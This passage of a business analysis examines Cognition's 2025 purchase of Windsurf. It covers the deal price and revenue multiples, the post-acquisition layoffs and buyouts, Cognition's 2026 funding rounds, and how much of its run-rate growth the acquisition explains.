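Cognition took over the whole business and, according to Temkin, all the staff Google had not hired. Most of what it bought had some drawback.

| What passed to Cognition | What reduced its value |
|---|---|
| The editor and its agent, Cascade | Cognition has since retired Cascade |
| The intellectual property | Google has a nonexclusive license to some of it |
| The trademark and brand | Cognition dropped the name within 11 months |
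| About 200 employees | The founders and many researchers had left |
| $82 million of ARR | Windsurf was losing money on its product |
| More than 350 enterprise customers | They could leave when their contracts ended |

Windsurf's annual recurring revenue from enterprise customers was doubling every quarter at the time of the sale, according to Sacra. But Windsurf lost money on its product, so faster growth could also mean larger losses.

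Cognition also got Windsurf's early SWE models, the forerunners of its present ones.

### A price of about three times revenue

Cognition did not disclose the price. Two sources gave Temkin an estimate of $250 million:

$250 million ÷ $82 million ≈ 3.0

OpenAI had offered about 37 times Windsurf's annualized sales, and Google paid about 29 times. Those multiples are only loosely comparable, because Google paid mostly for people and a license, while Cognition bought a business without its founders. If the estimate is right, Google and Cognition together paid $2.65 billion, 12% less than OpenAI had offered for the whole company.

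The business may have cost Cognition less than $250 million. Google's deal had left Windsurf with more than $100 million, and if that money was still in the company when Cognition bought it, the rest of the business cost about $150 million, or 1.8 times ARR. Temkin's sources did not say whether the cash was included, or how much of the price Cognition paid in its own shares.

A low price was reasonable in July 2025 because Windsurf had lost its founders, had limited access to Claude, and risked losing many customers within months. The price looks very low now partly because those customers didn't leave in large numbers and partly because investors came to value Cognition's revenue highly.

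Cognition also probably didn't have to wait the standard 30 days for antitrust review. It was cutting Windsurf's staff 18 days after it signed the deal. At $250 million, the purchase would have been above the basic American threshold for notification, but for deals of that size the rules also depend on how large the companies are.

### The August job cuts

On Friday, August 1, Cognition cut 30 people from the Windsurf team. It then offered nine months' salary to any of the roughly 200 remaining employees who chose to leave, according to an email seen by Mascarenhas and Huang (*Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*, The Information). Those who stayed would work six days and at least 80 hours a week. "We don't believe in work-life balance," Scott Wu wrote to the staff, according to *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

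In July, Cognition had promised that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds of the sale, and Wang had presented the sale as preserving their jobs. Storyboard18's *After acquisition, Cognition hits reset at Windsurf with layoffs and buyout offers* (2025) treats the cuts as a sharp turn away from a promise to "retain and reward the entire team". That is fair about retention, but there are no reports that Cognition took back the shares or the faster vesting. Nine months' pay was also generous for someone who already wanted to leave, though it was a worse offer for people who liked their jobs but had to look after children.

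The buyouts also suggest what Cognition valued in Windsurf. If the average salary was $200,000, an invented figure, and everyone had accepted, the cost would have been:

200 × $200,000 × 9/12 = $30 million

Cognition was therefore prepared to spend up to an eighth of the reported purchase price on paying newly acquired employees to leave. It evidently thought the product and customers were worth buying even if much of the team left. This is hard to reconcile with Wu's later praise for Windsurf's sales operation, unless most of the salespeople stayed. The August reports came too early to show how many employees accepted the offer.

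### From $10.2 billion to $78 billion

Cognition has raised money four times since the purchase. It raised $400 million in September 2025 and more than $6 billion in three rounds between May and December 2026. The table shows each valuation divided by the company's run-rate revenue at the time.

| Announced | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $10.2 billion | $155 million to $200 million, estimated | 51 to 66 |
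| May 27, 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| September 8, 2026 | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | 53 |
| December 3, 2026 | $78 billion | Over $1.4 billion | 56 |

The lower estimate for September 2025 adds Devin's $73 million of ARR in June to Windsurf's $82 million in July. The higher estimate assumes all of this revenue then grew by 30%, as the enterprise part did in the seven weeks after the purchase, according to Huxiu.

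Cognition's valuation tripled in 2026, but its multiple of run-rate revenue barely changed. The Next Web's *Cognition’s valuation doubled in 15 weeks* correctly concludes that investors in the year's first two rounds paid the same multiple for twice the revenue. The December multiple is slightly higher, partly because that valuation includes the $3 billion raised, as The Next Web's *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (2026) notes. Without that money, the multiple is about 54. Almost all the rise in Cognition's valuation therefore depends on the growth in its run rate.

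### What a $1.4 billion run rate leaves out

Cognition's run rate of $1.4 billion is equal to about $117 million a month, well above its average for the past year. Assuming that the run rate rose in a straight line between the announcements, starting from $155 million in mid-July 2025, its revenue for the year to December 3, 2026 was roughly:

- December 3 to May 27: an average run rate of $399 million for 175 days, or $191 million
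- May 27 to September 8: an average of $696 million for 104 days, or $198 million
- September 8 to December 3: an average of $1,150 million for 86 days, or $271 million

That adds up to about $660 million, so investors paid around 118 times the past year's revenue. This estimate is rough, partly because it mixes ARR with run-rate revenue, which Turing Post warns are different measures.

Run-rate revenue also leaves out costs, including what Cognition pays for the models it resells. Before the purchase, Cognition had burned less than $20 million in total, according to the September 2025 announcement quoted by VentureBeat. In 2026 its cash burn could reach $800 million, mostly for the servers that train and run AI, according to a report by The Information cited in Parekh (2026), *‘Coming from Behind’. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS. ARD #158*. Parekh compares the burn with a run rate of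 $900 million and calls it "most of the revenue", but it exceeds the revenue of $660 million estimated above.

Run-rate growth can also make acquired revenue look like growth in a company's own sales. Huxiu reports that Cognition's run rate rose about 13-fold, from $37 million in May 2025 to $492 million a year later, but only the later figure includes Windsurf. Measured from the two companies' combined run rate of $155 million, growth to May 2026 was just over threefold, which is still very fast.

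The starting figure is about twice the $73 million in ARR that Cognition gave for Devin in June 2025, so either Devin's revenue doubled in about a month or Cognition measured the two figures differently.

### Whether Windsurf made the growth possible

Huxiu argued in May 2026 that the purchase was almost the key to Cognition's recovery from Devin's poor early reception, because it gave the company a way into developers' daily work. Parekh calls what Google left behind "the stub" and marvels that it now belongs to a business with a $900 million run rate. But Windsurf didn't necessarily cause Cognition's growth just because it is part of the company. Showing that the purchase made the growth possible would require evidence that Devin could not have grown as fast alone, that Windsurf supplied what Devin lacked, and that the later growth came through what Windsurf supplied.

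Devin was growing quickly before the purchase. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025, even though Answer.AI's testers had found it very unreliable in January 2025. According to Sacra, the growth came mainly from individual developers and small teams who signed up on their own. Such growth costs little, but it seldom leads to contracts with large banks. Cognition already had some big customers, including Goldman Sachs, which began using Devin in July 2025. Devin could probably have kept growing, but Cognition would have needed a larger sales operation to sell it to more big companies.

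Windsurf had that operation, and many customers. It supplied 53% of the combined ARR ($82 million of $155 million), which supports Wu's statement that the purchase "more than doubled our ARR", quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). Wu also wrote that less than 5% of the two companies' enterprise customers overlapped. If that is a share of Windsurf's 350 enterprise customers, at most 17 were already buying Devin, and Cognition's salespeople could call more than 330 new companies. Wu called combining Devin with Windsurf's editor and sales force a "massive unlock".

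Cognition's early results don't clearly show an unlock, though. The 30% rise in combined enterprise ARR over seven weeks sounds impressive, but Windsurf's enterprise ARR had been doubling every quarter by itself. At that pace, it would have grown by 45% in seven weeks:

2^(7/13) ≈ 1.45

The combined business therefore seems to have grown more slowly than Windsurf had alone. The loss of the founders, the August cuts and customers' uncertainty could all have contributed, and 30% growth may have been good in the circumstances. But that growth isn't evidence that the two companies sold more together than they would have separately.

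The claim is weakest on the growth since then. Cognition doesn't report revenue by product, so Windsurf's present share could be almost anything. Two simple assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption about Windsurf's revenue since July 2025 | Windsurf's part of $1.4 billion | Growth in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| It has not grown | $82 million, or 6% | 18-fold |
| It has grown as fast as Devin's | About $740 million, or 53% | 9-fold |

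Under the first assumption, the purchase brought in useful revenue that is now a small part of the business. Under the second, Cognition would be about half its size without the purchase. Even a full breakdown by product would understate the purchase's contribution, because Devin contracts that Windsurf's salespeople won would count as Devin revenue.

### Other explanations for the growth

Better AI models would explain the timing of the growth more easily than the purchase does. Devin wrote 13% of Cognition's own code in December 2025 and 89% by May 2026, according to Cognition figures reported by The Decoder. Cognition's engineers had both Devin and Windsurf from July 2025, so owning Windsurf can't by itself explain a jump that began five months later. The likeliest cause is that Devin and the models it runs on became good enough for engineers to trust with more work. The Next Web rightly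 objects that a company that sells an AI engineer is the easiest possible customer for one, and Cognition's managers may have told everyone to use it. But customers' use of Devin also grew at about the same time, by 50% a month for six months, according to Huxiu, or about 11-fold in total.

Usage is an imperfect guide to revenue. Cognition partly credited its May revenue run rate to a tenfold rise in enterprise usage since January, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but the run rate had only tripled over a longer period. Customers may have been paying less per task, or using up credits they had already bought.

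The market was also growing. Enterprise spending on AI-native products rose 94% in a year, according to The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation*. Cognition grew much faster than that, so general demand for AI doesn't fully explain its growth. Demand for coding agents was stronger. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor in August 2026, and investors valued another rival, Factory, at $5 billion in September.

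Cognition now gives Windsurf very little credit. In September 2025, Wu called the purchase a major source of growth. A year later, Cognition announced its $48 billion valuation with a chart of Devin's monthly usage and no mention of Windsurf. When its run rate passed $1 billion on September 25, Cognition (2026) thanked companies that had adopted Devin. In its December announcement, Cognition (2026) highlights Devin Bots and security work but doesn't mention Devin Desktop. About 20% of Devin sessions now involve security work.

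These announcements are weaker evidence against Windsurf than they look. Since the June rename, Windsurf's customers have been Devin customers, so Cognition can report growth in "Devin" without separating the cloud agent from the editor. Companies also prefer to talk to investors about their newest products. Cognition calls Bots its fastest-growing product yet, but it launched them only 16 days before the December announcement, so they can't explain much of the $500 million rise in its run rate since September.

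Other parts of the announcement suggest that cloud Devin accounted for much of the rise. Customers were merging 95% more Devin pull requests a day than in September, and security scans had grown fivefold in two months. Both are mainly jobs for agents working without close supervision, which a company can buy without using Cognition's editor. Cognition has also found other ways to reach large companies, including an alliance it agreed in November with the consulting firm McKinsey to sell Devin to them, according to Dina (2026), in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*.

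Windsurf therefore explains most of the jump in revenue in July 2025 and probably brought Devin into many large companies sooner. It is a poor explanation for the ninefold growth since then, most of which came in 2026, when agents had improved and several competitors were also attracting large sums. "Made possible" is too strong, because Cognition might have built a sales force and an editor of its own, though that would have taken a year or so, while Cursor and the model makers signed up the same customers.

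The purchase could still have been an excellent bargain. Cognition paid about $3 for each dollar of Windsurf's run-rate revenue, while investors now pay more than $50 for each dollar of Cognition's.

### Doubts about the valuation

Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry's spending, responded to reports of the latest round by asking, "Why does this company need $5bn". If Cognition burns $800 million a year, the $3 billion it raised in December would last almost four years, and it had raised more than $3 billion earlier in 2026. It must expect to spend much faster, to buy other companies, or to need a large reserve. In May it said it might make more acquisitions, and Wu said that raising money let it stay independent. In August, SpaceX approached Cognition days after buying Cursor, but Cognition did not pursue a deal.

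Some skeptics doubt the product itself. The programmer George Hotz has called AI agents "the most costly mistakes" in the history of software development, according to The Decoder. Cognition, however, says that Citigroup has used Devin to cut its spending on technology vendors by 30%, a return of more than 20 times what it paid. If returns like that were typical, Cognition could charge much more, but Cognition chose this example, and other customers may have gained less.

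The Next Web raises a different concern, that Nvidia is both a customer and an investor in the September round, which would make it harder to judge how much of Cognition's revenue reflects ordinary demand. Customers often invest in their suppliers in AI, but Cognition's list of 38 investors in that round does not include Nvidia. The Next Web's criticism of the revenue figures is better supported, since they are unaudited and a few very large contracts could account for much of them.

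It also proposed a test for the next round. If the multiple stayed flat while revenue kept doubling, investors were showing discipline, and if it rose while growth slowed, they were not. Between May and September, Cognition's run rate was on course to double every 17 weeks. Between September and December, the doubling time lengthened to about 19 weeks, and the multiple rose from 53 to 56. By that test, the December price is a mild warning, though both changes are small and the revenue figures are rounded.

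The valuation depends on continued fast growth. If investors eventually valued Cognition at 10 times its run-rate revenue, which would still be generous for many software companies, it would need a run rate of $7.8 billion to be worth $78 billion. That is 5.6 times the present run rate. At its recent pace, Cognition would get there in about 11 months. If its run rate doubled only once a year, it would take two and a half years, and investors would have earned nothing by then. Andrew Sugrue, a founding partner at the investment firm Avenir, justified the price by calling AI coding "the largest market of AI". Avenir has reportedly put about $1 billion into Cognition, so he has a financial interest in that view.

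### Figures that would settle the matter

Cognition could settle most of the argument about Windsurf by publishing how many of Windsurf's 350 enterprise customers from July 2025 are still customers, what they pay now, and how many went on to buy cloud Devin. The purchase would deserve much of the credit if those customers provided $700 million of the $1.4 billion, but not if they provided $100 million.

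Even $700 million would need a comparison, because some of those companies would have bought Devin anyway. The best available comparison would be with similar companies that were customers of neither product in July 2025. If both groups adopted Devin at the same rate, the earlier relationship made little difference. Cognition's sales records should also show which contracts the former Windsurf salespeople won and how many of those salespeople stayed after August.

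The most useful figures for judging the valuation would be audited revenue for a full year, the gross margin after paying for models and servers, and the ten largest customers' share of revenue. Investors would also want to know how much customers spend in their second year with Devin, but most of Cognition's revenue is too new for that figure to mean much yet, since its run rate has almost tripled since May.
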